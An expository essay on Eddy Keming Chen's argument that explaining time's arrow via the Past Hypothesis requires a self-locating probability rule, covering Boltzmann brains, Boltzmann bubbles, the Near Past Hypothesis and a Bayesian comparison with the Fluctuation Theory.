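# Eddy Keming Chen on Self-Locating Probability, the Past Hypothesis and Boltzmann Brains

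## The arrow of time and beliefs about where one is

The arrow of time is the pattern by which physical processes run in one direction in time, as when ice melts in hot coffee, a gas spreads through a room or a banana turns black. On the standard view, the Past Hypothesis is enough to explain this pattern. It is the postulate that the universe began in a state of very low entropy (very roughly, very high order). In *Time's Arrow and Self-Locating Probability* (2021), Eddy Keming Chen, a philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, argues that if the universe lasts long enough to contain many copies of us, the explanation also needs a probability rule for where in time we are. He argues that a similar rule would help a rival theory just as much, and on that theory most of our beliefs about the past are false.

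The paper came out online in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* in September 2021 and in print in 2022. Chen had first posted it on the preprint server arXiv in January 2020 as *Time's Arrow and De Se Probabilities* ("de se" is Latin for "about oneself"). *The Past Hypothesis and the Nature of Physical Laws* (Chen 2020) defends the Past Hypothesis as a candidate for a fundamental law of nature, and Chen raises the worry about self-location from within that programme. The Past Hypothesis does not explain the arrow of time if probabilities about one's own position have no place in a scientific explanation, but if they do have a place, we cannot use our evidence to decide between the Past Hypothesis and its rival.

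### Entropy and the reversibility problem

Chen uses "the arrow of time" to mean only the asymmetry of entropy, which is lower in the past and higher in the future. He leaves aside the sense that time flows. The account of entropy he uses goes back to the Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, and a gas in a box illustrates how it works.

A microstate of the gas is the exact position and velocity of every molecule. A macrostate is its condition in large-scale terms such as temperature, pressure and density, and a vast number of microstates realise each one. Each molecule needs three numbers for its position and three for its momentum, so a microstate of N molecules corresponds to a single point in a space of 6N dimensions, which physicists call phase space. The macrostates divide this space into regions of very unequal size. Boltzmann's entropy measures the size of the region in which the microstate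 lies:

S = k log |Γ|

Here Γ is the macrostate that contains the microstate, |Γ| is its volume in phase space, and k is a constant that converts between microscopic and macroscopic units.

The regions differ enormously in size. Goldstein, in *Boltzmann's Approach to Statistical Mechanics* (2001), compares a gas confined to the left half of a box with the same gas free to fill it. Each of the N molecules has twice as much room in the full box, so the available volume of phase space is 2^N times larger. With 10^20 molecules, that factor is a number some 30 billion billion digits long. Entropy is k times the logarithm of the volume, so it rises by Nk log 2, in proportion to the amount of gas. Equilibrium, the macrostate in which the gas is spread evenly, therefore fills nearly the whole of phase space at a given energy. A gas that starts out bunched in a corner will pass into larger and larger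 regions of phase space unless its molecules happen to move in an extremely special way.

This reasoning doesn't specify a direction of time, which creates a problem. Newton's law F = ma is reversible, so if the final velocities in any motion that obeys it were reversed, the particles would retrace their paths. *Taming Entanglement* (2025) recounts how Josef Loschmidt, Boltzmann's teacher and colleague in Vienna, raised this as an objection in the 1870s. Suppose all one knows is that a sealed glass of water holds a half-melted ice cube, and suppose every microstate compatible with that is equally probable. Nearly all of these microstates lead to a more melted cube ten minutes later. Reversing every velocity in them gives microstates that look the same and take up the same volume, but in which the cube was more melted ten minutes *earlier*. So in nearly all the microstates compatible with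 a half-melted cube, entropy is higher both before and after the present, which means that the cube formed by chance out of lukewarm water and is now melting again.

Nobody believes this about ice cubes. *Topics on Foundations of Physics* (2026) describes the reasoning as a good prediction about the future and a "disastrous retrodiction" about the past. Applied to the present macrostate of the whole world, the same count implies that our memories and records are probably wrong, since they too would be more likely to arise by chance than from the lower-entropy past that they seem to record. Simply assuming that entropy used to be lower does not help. Rovelli and Wolpert (2024), in *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument*, observe that on this way of counting, a lower-entropy past adds a further improbability to that of the present.

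### The Mentaculus Theory and the Fluctuation Theory

David Albert, the philosopher who named the Past Hypothesis in 2000, spreads probability over the microstates compatible with a very low-entropy macrostate at the Big Bang, rather than over all those compatible with the present. He then works forward with the laws of physics. From that starting point entropy is very likely to increase, and there is no earlier time at which it could have been higher.

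The full package is the Mentaculus Theory. Barry Loewer, who works on it with Albert, took the name from a book in the Coen brothers' film *A Serious Man*, a "probability map of the universe". Chen states it as three postulates:

1. The fundamental dynamical laws, which determine how each microstate evolves.
2. The Past Hypothesis: at the Big Bang the universe was in a particular macrostate, M(0), of extremely low entropy.
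3. The Statistical Postulate: a uniform probability distribution over the microstates that realise M(0).

Without the Past Hypothesis, the disastrous retrodiction returns. The need for the Statistical Postulate is less obvious. Because the laws are reversible, we should expect M(0) to contain some "bad" microstates from which entropy decreases, and the first two postulates alone do not rule out that our universe started in one of them. The Statistical Postulate's uniform distribution makes this overwhelmingly improbable but not impossible, so the second law of thermodynamics, that the entropy of a closed system never decreases, holds only with overwhelming probability. Albert and Loewer argue that the postulates together also explain why we have records of the past and not of the future, and that they help to justify our ordinary inferences about history.

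Cosmologists do have evidence that the early universe was special. Matter then was spread almost evenly, which is a state of very low entropy because gravity tends to make matter clump, and clumped states have higher entropy. For a gas in a box, where gravity has little effect, an even spread is instead the state of *highest* entropy. A harder question is whether Boltzmann's reasoning, which works for closed systems inside the universe, also applies to the universe as a whole. *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (2025) lists this as a separate condition that the Past Hypothesis has to meet. Chen grants it, and any doubt about it would also weaken the rival theory, which applies the same reasoning to the same universe.

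That rival, the Fluctuation Theory, is the Mentaculus Theory without the Past Hypothesis. It keeps the same laws, but its uniform distribution covers every microstate at the universe's energy. A universe chosen at random from this distribution almost certainly starts in equilibrium and stays there for an immense time. Entropy sometimes dips by chance. Larger dips are much rarer than small ones, but eventually one reaches M(0). From then on, events can unfold just as they do on the Mentaculus Theory, with galaxies, planets and people.

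This idea also comes from Boltzmann, who credited it in *On certain Questions of the Theory of Gases* (1895) to a former assistant, Dr. Schuetz. On this view, the universe as a whole rests forever in thermal equilibrium, and the larger it is, the better the chance that some part of it is far from equilibrium. Two years later, in a reply to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, Boltzmann began by assuming that our surroundings had evolved from an improbable state, which sounds like the Past Hypothesis. But Goldstein points out that Boltzmann favoured fluctuations towards the end of the same article.

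The Fluctuation Theory is appealing because it does not need to postulate that the universe began in M(0). Roger Penrose estimated that M(0) takes up about 1 part in 10^(10^123) of phase space. If a closed universe with 10^80 protons and neutrons collapsed into a single black hole, its entropy in natural units would be about 10^123. Since entropy is the logarithm of a volume, the whole of phase space would have a volume of around 10^(10^123), which is so large that the exact initial entropy makes no difference to the estimate. (If phase space is infinite, as some physicists suspect, the estimate fails.) A postulate that picks out such a small region looks contrived, and Chen grants that it would be more satisfying to explain such a beginning than to assume it as an axiom. The Fluctuation Theory is simpler by one postulate, and it does not build an asymmetry between past and future into its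 foundations.

Richard Feynman thought the fluctuation explanation was "ridiculous". If our order came from a fluctuation, he argued, the fluctuation should be no larger than necessary, and we should find disorder wherever we had not yet looked. But when historians open another book, its account of Napoleon matches the others, and palaeontologists dig up the kind of bones they expected. This strong objection depends on a view about which fluctuation we should expect to be in, and the physics so far does not provide one.

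Chen's problem arises for either theory only if large fluctuations are possible, which Chen assumes. A theorem of Henri Poincaré offers some support for this assumption. If the dynamics preserves volume in phase space, as classical mechanics does, and the total volume is finite, then almost every microstate that starts in a given region returns to it infinitely many times. Whether our universe's state space is finite is an open question. The theorem is also weaker than the Fluctuation Theory requires, because a universe that starts in equilibrium need only return to equilibrium. Something like ergodicity would be enough for the universe to reach M(0), since it would then spend time in each region in proportion to the region's volume over the long run. Goldstein puts the recurrence time for an ordinary box of gas at about 10^(10^20), a number so large that the unit of time hardly matters.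 Chen does not insist on full recurrence, since a smaller or more local fluctuation might account for what we observe. Chen also holds that the problem would be worth studying even if our universe allowed no fluctuations.

### Belief about one's place in the world

Comparing the two theories can lead to opposite conclusions about the Fluctuation Theory. It looks hopeless because deep fluctuations are so rare that we should expect to find ourselves in equilibrium. Yet it also looks acceptable because, given enough time, some creatures are bound to find themselves in a state exactly like ours. Chen argues that these arguments concern probabilities of different things, and that explaining the difference requires some philosophy from outside physics.

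John Perry imagined an amnesiac, Rudolf Lingens, lost in the Stanford library. Lingens reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library, but he could learn any number of such facts without learning that *he* is Lingens or that *this* is aisle five, floor six. He lacks knowledge of his own place in the world. A person can also lack knowledge of their place in time. In another of Perry's cases, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022), a professor knows all along that a meeting starts at noon but sits motionless in the office until realizing that it starts *now*.

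David Lewis proposed a way to model such beliefs. A possible world is a complete way things might be. A centered world is a possible world together with a marked individual at a time, like a map with a "you are here" arrow. Ordinary beliefs distinguish between worlds, while self-locating beliefs can also distinguish between positions inside a single world. Take somebody who is certain that the actual world is w, where w contains two people, A and B, whose experiences at time t are exactly alike. This person may still wonder which of the two to identify with, and equal uncertainty is a probability of 0.5 for the pair (w, A at t) and 0.5 for the pair (w, B at t). Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, call each such person-at-a-time a "center" and speak of the rational probability, given one's evidence, that one occupies it. (This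 is Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, not Sheldon Goldstein the mathematician.)

Some philosophers deny that self-locating beliefs are a distinctive kind of belief. Chen does not think this matters much to the argument, which works the same way if a doubter treats the probabilities as merely "agent-linked", that is, about particular agents such as you and me.

A simple example shows how much the two probabilities can differ. Suppose the history of a fluctuating universe is divided into stretches of equal length, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of containing a fluctuation down to M(0). Over ten million stretches, the probability of at least one such fluctuation is 1 − (1 − 10^−6)^(10^7), or about 0.99995, and it approaches 1 as the history gets longer. But if every stretch is equally likely to be ours, the probability that *we* are in one with such a fluctuation is one in a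 million, however long the history is. With the real figures, the two probabilities differ by a vastly larger factor.

The low number, unlike the high one, depends on the premise that the probability of our being in some interval of time is proportional to its length, so that the second billion years of cosmic history are as likely to be ours as the first. Neither the dynamical laws nor the uniform distribution over microstates includes this premise. It is also crude as it stands. Nobody is alive in equilibrium, so on Lewis's model there are no positions there for us to occupy, and over an endless history no uniform distribution exists, because equal probabilities for infinitely many equal intervals cannot add up to 1. Still, anyone who rejects the Fluctuation Theory because fluctuations are rare relies on some premise of this kind. The Mentaculus Theory needs one too. A universe that begins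 in M(0) will also reach equilibrium, and if it lasts long enough it will also fluctuate, so Chen adds a rule to the theory, the Near Past Hypothesis, that places us before the first equilibrium.

### What counts as evidence

We have to decide what our evidence is before we can ask which theory fits it better, and much of Chen's later argument depends on how he decides this. He thinks evidence limited to one's present experience would be too little for a scientific question, and he takes it that we are justified in believing in the external world and in rejecting the idea that we are brains in vats. But he also thinks the evidence should leave out whatever we know only by inference, because the question is whether those inferences are justified. That excludes the exact microstate of the universe and all of its past and future states.

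The remaining evidence, which Chen calls E, is close to what Albert calls the "directly surveyable" condition of the world. E is the macrostate of the universe at this moment, a state of medium entropy. It includes the present arrangement of galaxies, planets, tables, observers, photographs and newspapers. It includes a photograph of a five-year-old, but not the fact that there once was such a child. Chen admits that E includes too much, since no one surveys all the galaxies, but he expects the arguments to hold if E is narrowed in any reasonable way.

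Rovelli and Wolpert would object to the opposite fault. They criticize the usual argument that we are probably products of a fluctuation, which starts from the laws of physics and our present data. Laws relate the state of the world at one time to its state at another, they point out, so data from a single moment cannot support any law. We learned the laws by trusting records of earlier observations. If we still trust those records, we are not a fluctuation. If we don't, we lose our reason to believe the laws the argument depends on. They compare the argument to convicting a man based on one security video when a second would clear him.

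Rovelli and Wolpert are right that no one could have learned F = ma from E alone. But Chen starts with two theories that have the same dynamical laws and asks only whether anything we can survey now favours one over the other. Including the remote past in the evidence would settle that question by stipulation. Rovelli and Wolpert's requirement that our records be statistically reliable also leaves open how far back they must be reliable. The experiments behind modern physics span a few centuries, while the Big Bang was about 14 billion years ago.

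## Choosing a rule for where we are in time

The evidence E can occur more than once. On the Mentaculus Theory it occurs as the universe moves from M(0) towards equilibrium, and on either theory it can also occur whenever there is a large enough fluctuation. Neither theory implies anything about our own past until we add a rule for which occurrence is ours. Chen considers three rules that spread probability evenly over our possible positions, each over a narrower set than the last. None of them yields the past we remember on either theory, so he turns to a rule that is explicitly biased towards the beginning of the universe.

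### Three rules of indifference

The simplest rule is that equal stretches of time are equally likely to be ours. Chen calls it PoI-De-Se, where "PoI" stands for "principle of indifference". This rule made the Fluctuation Theory look hopeless, and it is just as damaging to the Mentaculus Theory. If the universe lasts long enough, the time between the Big Bang and the first equilibrium is a negligible part of its history, so on either theory we should expect to be in equilibrium, where nobody can live. An endless history has no uniform distribution over time. Chen mentions using a bell curve centred on some moment instead, but that favours the times near the centre.

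An obvious repair is to start from the fact that one exists and is having certain experiences, which Chen thinks a person knows a priori. If experience requires a brain or something like one, we can rule out every period that contains no brain with our experiences. Under the amended rule, PoI-De-Se*, we are equally likely to be any of the remaining brains.

Unfortunately, most of those brains are not in people. If the universe behaves roughly ergodically, Boltzmann's formula for entropy implies that in the long run, for a macrostate whose entropy is ΔS below that of equilibrium,

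time in the macrostate / time in equilibrium = e^(−ΔS/k)

Each further drop of k in entropy makes a macrostate about 2.7 times rarer. Because k is a tiny amount of entropy, even a modest drop makes a macrostate far rarer. A brain floating alone in equilibrium needs a much smaller dip than a brain with a body, a planet and a galaxy around it, so it is far less rare.

Eric Winsberg, in *Bumps on the Road to Here (from Eternity)* (2012), follows this reasoning step by step. The universe is much more likely to fluctuate into a single room, with light that seems to have bounced off a city outside the window, than into the room and the city. A book about the history of the Roman Empire is more likely to have formed by chance than to record a real empire. A brain that only seems to see the book is even more likely. Such brains are called Boltzmann brains, and PoI-De-Se* implies that we are almost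 certainly among them, a conclusion Chen calls absurd.

A universe that starts in M(0) has the same problem, so this is not a reason to prefer the Mentaculus Theory. Such a universe passes through its first epoch once, and after that it can produce lone brains for as long as it lasts. Winsberg adds that the problem does not depend on classical recurrence. Dark energy may be taking our universe towards de Sitter space, a nearly empty, expanding state in which quantum fluctuations would also produce lone brains.

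Physics alone does not imply that a lone brain has experiences. Bradford Saad points out in *Lessons from the Void* that the worry also depends on "phenomenal internalism", the thesis that, given our laws of nature, a brain's internal physical state determines what its owner experiences. If that thesis is false, a lone brain could match yours exactly and experience nothing, and PoI-De-Se* would not count it. But Saad accepts that larger "Boltzmann creatures", which also copy an observer's local surroundings, would then raise the same problem. To deal with them, Saad sketches a theory on which every experience depends directly on the state of the entire universe.

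Chen tries a less radical rule, PoI-De-Se**, which stipulates that our surroundings are real. It makes us equally likely to be any observer in any occurrence of E, which includes the Earth, the solar system and the Milky Way. The rule is related to Adam Elga's principle that similar centered worlds deserve equal credence. It rules out lone brains but still gets the past wrong. In the smallest fluctuation that contains E, entropy falls only to E's level and then returns to its equilibrium value. Such fluctuations vastly outnumber the ones that reach M(0) first, and in a long-lived Mentaculus universe they also vastly outnumber the single first epoch. So on both theories we should expect entropy to have been higher in the past, which is the disastrous retrodiction again.

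An invented example makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a Mentaculus universe contains 1,000 observers with your present experiences. One lives in the first epoch, 9 live in later fluctuations that reproduce the whole present macrostate, and 990 are lone brains. PoI-De-Se counts times rather than observers, so it does not apply here, but the other rules give these probabilities:

| Rule | You live in the first epoch | You live in a later copy of the present macrostate | You are a lone brain |
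|---|---|---|---|
| PoI-De-Se*: any observer with your experiences | 0.1% | 0.9% | 99% |
| PoI-De-Se**: any observer in an occurrence of E | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Near Past Hypothesis | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With realistic ratios, both the 0.1% and the 10% would be practically zero. A Fluctuation universe has no privileged first epoch. The closest equivalent to that one lucky observer would be someone living after a dip all the way to M(0).

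### The Near Past Hypothesis

The Near Past Hypothesis places us in the first epoch, between the time of M(0) and the first equilibrium, and makes us equally likely to be any ordinary observer there who has our current experiences. Troublesome fluctuations probably do not happen in that epoch, so given E, we can infer that entropy was very probably lower in the past and will be higher in the future.

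Chen admits that the rule is very informative, "perhaps too informative for a self-locating distribution". It would be more compelling if it followed from more self-evident principles of rationality, but he does not see how to derive it from them. He therefore adds it to the Mentaculus Theory as another fundamental postulate. His Self-Location Thesis is that the theory needs an additional postulate about self-locating probabilities to explain the arrow of time. The thesis assumes a universe that lasts long enough to fluctuate, since the rule would have nothing to exclude in a universe that ended before its first equilibrium.

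Chen believes the name "Near Past Hypothesis" comes from Winsberg's chapter *The Metaphysical Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2023), which Chen cites in a 2010 version. Winsberg's hypothesis, like a similar one of Loewer's, is that we live in the first epoch, with no mention of probability. Chen regards this as an implicit probability distribution that puts all the probability inside the first epoch. His own version also covers the unlikely worlds in which copies of us form by chance within the first epoch. Together with the Statistical Postulate, it still implies that we are most likely normal observers. Chen's later argument works with either version.

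Winsberg used the Near Past Hypothesis for a different purpose. Albert and Loewer hold that the Mentaculus underlies the laws of every science, including biology and economics. One of their examples, which Brad Weslake discusses in *Statistical Mechanical Imperialism*, is John Arbuthnot's discovery that male births had outnumbered female births in London for 82 years from 1623. Albert and Loewer argue that since this regularity is well confirmed, the Mentaculus must make it probable. But without the Near Past Hypothesis, the birth records are more likely to be products of a fluctuation. We can recover the regularity only by adding a statement about where we are, and Winsberg takes the need for such a statement as a reason to regard the special sciences as autonomous. Weslake separately doubts that the Mentaculus's success in thermodynamic tests gives us much reason to trust the probabilities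 it assigns to everything else.

In the 2012 paper, Winsberg used the hypothesis to resist a more ambitious proposal by the physicist Sean Carroll, developed partly with Jennifer Chen. Carroll wanted to explain the low-entropy beginning rather than postulate it, and to avoid Boltzmann brains without ruling them out by stipulation. In the model, a universe of very high entropy occasionally produces "baby universes" that begin with low entropy. Winsberg doubts that this removes the problem, since each baby universe adds one real Big Bang and the potential for innumerable brains that falsely remember one. Adding the Near Past Hypothesis is a simpler response. He considers its justification "transcendental", meaning that we must accept the hypothesis to have any evidence for physics at all.

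This is a good reason to trust the records physics depends on, and no observation could replace it, because a Boltzmann brain would have exactly the experiences we do. It is a weaker reason to believe in the whole first epoch, since a much shorter normal history might be enough to make those records reliable.

### A law of physics or a norm of reasoning

Chen (2020) defends the Past Hypothesis as a candidate for a fundamental law. He writes that he is "not sure" whether the Near Past Hypothesis could be one too or is merely a principle of rationality. Unlike the Past Hypothesis, it describes us rather than the universe, and we could know every fact about the universe as a whole without knowing whether the Near Past Hypothesis was true.

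Isaac Wilhelm's work offers a way to treat such a rule as a law. Under David Lewis's Principal Principle, a rational person who knows that an event has chance x, and has no better information, should believe to degree x that it happens. Wilhelm, in *Centering the Principal Principle* (2020), extends this to "centered chances", the objective chances of propositions such as "it is Monday". Wilhelm explains these chances through the best-system account of laws, on which the laws are part of whatever summary of the world best balances simplicity, strength and fit with the facts.

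Wilhelm imagines a world in which everybody falls asleep on Sunday and wakes on Monday, and a natural process flips a coin that evening. If it lands heads, everyone sleeps until Wednesday. If it lands tails, a gas erases their memory of Monday and they wake on Tuesday as well. Two typical weeks contain two Monday awakenings and one Tuesday awakening, which nobody can tell apart at first. Scientists in this world would want their best theory to include a two-thirds chance that it is Monday when they wake.

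Wilhelm argues that cosmologists may need chances of this kind too. In a large enough universe, somebody is almost certain to observe the data that we observe, so to test a theory we need the probability that *we* observe them. The physicists Mark Srednicki and James Hartle call a rule that supplies such probabilities a "xerographic distribution". Dogramaci and colleagues interpret Srednicki and Hartle as choosing this rule case by case, on pragmatic grounds.

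Wilhelm's account shows how a self-locating rule could be a law, but it does not obviously favour the Near Past Hypothesis. Best-system chances summarise frequencies. In the invented universe above, one in a thousand observers with your experiences lives in the first epoch, so the natural summary is a 0.1% chance that you live there, the same as PoI-De-Se* gives. Wilhelm also allows chances relative to a particular community, and relative to the people of the first epoch the chance would be 100%. But we could use that chance only if we already knew we were among them.

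Quantum mechanics may offer a precedent for self-locating laws. On the many-worlds interpretation, a measurement splits the world into branches with a copy of the experimenter on each. Chen suggests that the Born rule, which gives the probabilities of the outcomes, could be a self-locating norm that physicists postulate rather than derive. Wilhelm, in *Centering the Everett Interpretation*, treats these probabilities as centered chances. Jerome Romagosa, in *Centered Chance in the Everett Interpretation*, observes that this view challenges an "orthodox assumption" that fundamental laws concern only uncentered facts. Anyone who calls the Near Past Hypothesis a law must give up the same assumption.

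If the rule is instead a norm of reasoning, we need a reason to follow it. Dogramaci and colleagues examine a related norm, Center Bias, which gives a lower probability to positions whose occupants are massively deceived. One motivation for it is that the usual defences of trusting our own evidence do not extend to everybody else. Perhaps I must assume that I am not deceived to inquire into anything. But I do not need to assume the same about other people, and Center Bias does not require me to.

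Awkwardly, this bias can make a fair coin more likely to land tails for someone who doesn't know what day it is. Suppose an undeceived person lives on Monday and dies that evening, and then a fair coin is tossed. After heads, a deceived person is born on Tuesday, and after tails, an undeceived one. Nobody else ever exists. Before the toss, heads and tails should be equally likely, so the Monday position gets the same weight whether the coin will land heads or tails, say 1 in each case. The undeceived person on Tuesday also gets 1. If the bias makes deceived positions ten times less probable, the deceived person gets 0.1. Heads then has 1.1 of the total weight of 3.1, or about 35%.

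Center Bias would not give us the Near Past Hypothesis. Dogramaci and colleagues note that Center Bias would count against an astronomer in a very large Boltzmann bubble, but need not count against a farmer there who has never thought about cosmology. The Near Past Hypothesis excludes them both. In *Against Self-Location* (2024), Emily Adlam argues that no way of assigning purely self-locating credences is rationally compelling, and that indifference is not an a priori principle. If Adlam is right, reason alone requires neither the three rules of indifference nor the Near Past Hypothesis.

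### The Medium Entropy Hypothesis

A defender of the Fluctuation Theory can also propose a rule for where we are in time. Chen's Medium Entropy Hypothesis (MEH) places us in a fluctuation much deeper than those that make lone brains but much shallower than a dip to M(0). It also requires that the fluctuated state have "strong correlations", and that we be equally likely to be any observer in such a state who has our current experiences. Lone brains might form inside these fluctuations too, but they would be so rare that we are very unlikely to be among them.

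The correlations are necessary because medium entropy does not guarantee a sensible world. A fluctuation with the same entropy as E could contain Napoleon's left shoe but not the right one, or a photograph of Barack Obama but no Barack Obama. Most medium-entropy fluctuations are like this, so a rule based only on entropy would lead us to expect a jumble.

It would be hard to list all the correlations that a normal world should have, such as shoes coming in pairs. The Mentaculus Theory does not need a list, because these correlations arise in a world that has developed from M(0) in the usual way. Chen uses this to define a "normal macrostate" as one that the Near Past Hypothesis would also allow. The revised rule, MEH', places us in a normal macrostate that a medium-sized fluctuation has produced. The phrase "the same kind of correlations" is vague, but so is the Past Hypothesis, since there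 is no exact way to divide phase space into macrostates.

MEH' also answers Feynman's objection, because in a normal macrostate the next book about Napoleon agrees with the others and the next fossil has the expected shape. Under MEH', though, the books and fossils did not come about the way historians and palaeontologists think.

### Boltzmann bubbles

Chen calls a fluctuation of this kind a Boltzmann bubble. A Boltzmann brain is wrong about its present surroundings as well as its past, because the world it seems to see isn't there. A person in a Boltzmann bubble has a body and lives among other people, in surroundings that include football stadiums, motorcycles, Jupiter and the Milky Way. That person is largely right about the present but mistaken about how it all came to be there. Chen thinks our philosophical reasons for denying that we are brains in vats may also count against our being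 Boltzmann brains, but are much less clear-cut against our being in Boltzmann bubbles.

In the smallest bubble that fits our evidence, E is the point of lowest entropy. As with the half-melted ice cube, for nearly all the microstates that realise E, entropy is higher both before and after, and the Fluctuation Theory has no Past Hypothesis to exclude these microstates. A banana that is yellow at that point will therefore be browner tomorrow and was probably browner yesterday too.

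A bubble can also last for some time. If a fluctuation reaches a state of slightly lower entropy that develops into E five days later, its inhabitants have five days of normal history behind them. Boltzmann suggested, in a passage that Winsberg quotes, that living beings in a fluctuation would think of time as running from less probable states to more probable ones, so they would regard the fluctuation's lowest-entropy state as their past. Chen asks whether we can rule out a priori that our normal history is only five days long, or five years, and finds no clear place to draw the line.

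The most reassuring bubble would reach back about 14 billion years to a state like M(0), and its inhabitants would be right about nearly all of their past. But it would be extremely rare. To give us one more day of real history, a fluctuation has to reach the lower entropy of the day before, and the formula for dips makes deeper dips exponentially rarer. If the only difference between two states were that the deeper one had all the gas in a single box of 10^20 molecules gathered in one half, the deeper state would be 2^(10^20) times rarer. A dip to M(0) requires a similarly improbable arrangement of all the matter in the observable universe.

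Chen therefore gives a 14-billion-year version of the rule a far lower prior probability than MEH'. He compares the choice to drawing a ball from an urn. If we know the ball is blue, and the urn contains many more navy balls than sky-blue ones, we should bet on navy. Lone brains are more common still, but they do not match E, so Chen can exclude them, just as we can exclude red balls once we know the ball is blue.

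It is less clear that Chen can use the urn against the 14-billion-year rule while accepting the Near Past Hypothesis. In a long-lived Mentaculus universe, observers in small bubbles also vastly outnumber those in the first epoch, and both match E. The Near Past Hypothesis overrides that count. A defender of the Fluctuation Theory could likewise secure a normal past by postulating that we live in one of the rare deep fluctuations. To prefer the small bubbles, Chen needs a reason to count observers on the Fluctuation Theory but ignore the count on the Mentaculus.

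## Weighing the two theories against the evidence

Each theory now has a rule that places us in surroundings like ours, so we can ask which fits the evidence E better. Chen uses Bayes's theorem, which governs how confidence in a theory should change in the light of evidence. For two rival theories it can be written as a ratio:

P(T_F | E) / P(T_M | E) = [P(T_F) / P(T_M)] × [P(E | T_F) / P(E | T_M)]

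T_F is the Fluctuation Theory and T_M is the Mentaculus Theory. The left side compares their probabilities once we have the evidence (their posteriors). On the right, the first ratio compares their probabilities beforehand (their priors), and the second compares the probabilities they give the evidence (their likelihoods).

### The two Master Arguments

A defender of the Mentaculus Theory would like to make what Chen calls the Master Argument. Its premises are that E is much less likely on the Fluctuation Theory than on the Mentaculus Theory, and that the two theories have roughly equal priors. It follows that the Fluctuation Theory is much less probable than the Mentaculus Theory given E. If E were a million times less likely on the Fluctuation Theory, even someone who began 90% confident in that theory should then give it less than one chance in 100,000.

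The argument is valid, but its first premise depends on treating the theories unequally. If every time is equally likely to be ours, E is improbable under both theories. The premise becomes true if we add the Near Past Hypothesis (NPH) to the Mentaculus Theory and add nothing comparable to its rival.

In his revised argument, Chen gives each theory its own rule about where we are located. T_M* is the Mentaculus Theory with NPH, and T_F* is the Fluctuation Theory with MEH'. MEH' places us in a normal macrostate produced by a medium-sized fluctuation. The evidence becomes E*, the self-locating claim that we are in macrostate E.

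- P1*: E* is exactly as likely on T_F* as on T_M*.
- P2*: T_F* and T_M* have roughly equal priors.
- C*: Given E*, T_F* and T_M* are roughly equally probable.

Suppose each theory gives E* a probability of one in a thousand. With priors of 0.5 each, the posterior of T_M* is (0.5 × 0.001) / (0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.001) = 0.5. With priors of 0.9 for T_M* and 0.1 for T_F*, it is (0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.001) = 0.9. The 0.001 cancels, as any shared nonzero probability would, so E* should not change anyone's confidence in either theory. If P1* is true, choosing between the theories therefore depends entirely on P2*.

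### Equal likelihoods

Chen's reason for P1* is that both theories allow exactly the same macrostates to be our current one, so the same proportion of them fits E. But a likelihood also depends on how probable each allowed macrostate is. Suppose there are only two normal macrostates, A and B, and B's entropy is higher by 14k, a tiny amount. The Mentaculus Theory might give them equal probabilities, since a universe developing from M(0) passes through both. Fluctuations, however, produce B about e^14 (more than a million) times as often as A. If our evidence is A, its likelihood is 1/2 on T_M* and less than one in a million on T_F*.

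Chen can repair this by stipulating that the normal macrostates have the same probabilities under MEH' as under NPH, which makes P1* true by construction. Dogramaci, in the draft paper *Boltzmannian Skepticism about the Past and the Future*, treats Chen's rival hypothesis as one designed to give our evidence the same likelihood. But with this stipulation, T_F* copies both its list of macrostates and their probabilities from its competitor, which makes it look more contrived and P2* harder to defend.

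### Equal priors

Chen assumes that simpler and less ad hoc theories deserve higher priors, and judges the two theories to be about equal. MEH' looks ad hoc because it selects the few fluctuations that resemble a normal world, but NPH is also selective, since it picks one epoch out of a possibly endless history. MEH' also relies on NPH to define a "normal macrostate", which Chen thinks may count slightly against it, but not enough to matter. Dogramaci agrees that this reliance is harmless, since referring to an event as "the cause of" one we have seen does not make the event we saw simpler than its cause.

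However, the normal macrostates in T_F* have no short description except as the ones that could develop from M(0). A full statement of T_F* therefore has to describe M(0) too, although on this theory our world probably did not come from it. The Fluctuation Theory was originally appealing because it did not need M(0) as a postulate, and T_F* loses much of that advantage. This doesn't refute P2*, because Chen needs only rough equality and there is no exact measure of simplicity. But a reasonable person could give T_F* a prior of 0.1 rather than 0.5, and the evidence would give them no reason to raise it.

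### Scepticism about the past

If we are considering only these two theories and P2* is true, we should be about 50% confident in T_F*. On that theory, entropy was probably higher in the past, so Chen's photograph of a five-year-old doesn't resemble anyone in his past, and five years "ago" he had more wrinkles and less hair. We should therefore be about 50% confident that most of our beliefs about the past are false.

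The doubt spreads to the present and future. Chen believes that tigers are dangerous because of what he learned years ago, but if T_F* is true, he probably never learned it. Considering further theories would lower the probability of T_F* below 0.5, though Chen thinks it would remain significant as long as nobody has a better concrete proposal. He writes that he does not yet know how someone convinced by the argument should live.

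### Theories that undermine their own evidence

An obvious objection to T_F* is that it discredits the evidence for the physics it is built on. Rovelli and Wolpert make a similar objection, and Dogramaci finds a version of it in Albert's *Time and Chance* (2000). In that version, anyone who doubts the Past Hypothesis must also distrust the data behind the dynamical laws, so an argument from those laws cannot give us a convincing reason to doubt the hypothesis. Sean Carroll argues similarly against Boltzmann brains, and calls belief in a theory that discredits its own evidence "cognitively unstable".

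Chen replies with a revised rule that lengthens the bubble, placing us 500 years after the point of lowest entropy in a fluctuation. Every experiment since the scientific revolution then really took place. The Middle Ages did not happen as we think, but the evidence for physics does not depend on them. Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025), in *Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, the H theorem*, construct a similar case in which entropy was lowest in the year 1000, and agree that it avoids the instability objection.

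Chen stops at 500 years because 500-year bubbles vastly outnumber 501-year ones, and probably all longer ones combined. We should therefore accept only as much normal history as we need to support the physics.

This reply also makes the scepticism much less radical. In a 500-year bubble, Chen was once five years old and did learn about tigers, but his beliefs about dinosaurs, ice ages, medieval kings and the Big Bang are false. That is still a great many false beliefs, but Chen first describes a scenario in which his personal memories are false too. The shortest bubbles would have that result, and they are the ones the instability objection threatens.

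Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, argues that the instability is an illusion. In Elga's example, you swallow a pill from what you take to be an aspirin bottle, then read on the label that it contains Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate random drug descriptions on pill bottles. If you believe the label, you have reason to distrust your reading of it. But if you then decide that you didn't take the drug, you no longer have that reason, and your reading is evidence that you did.

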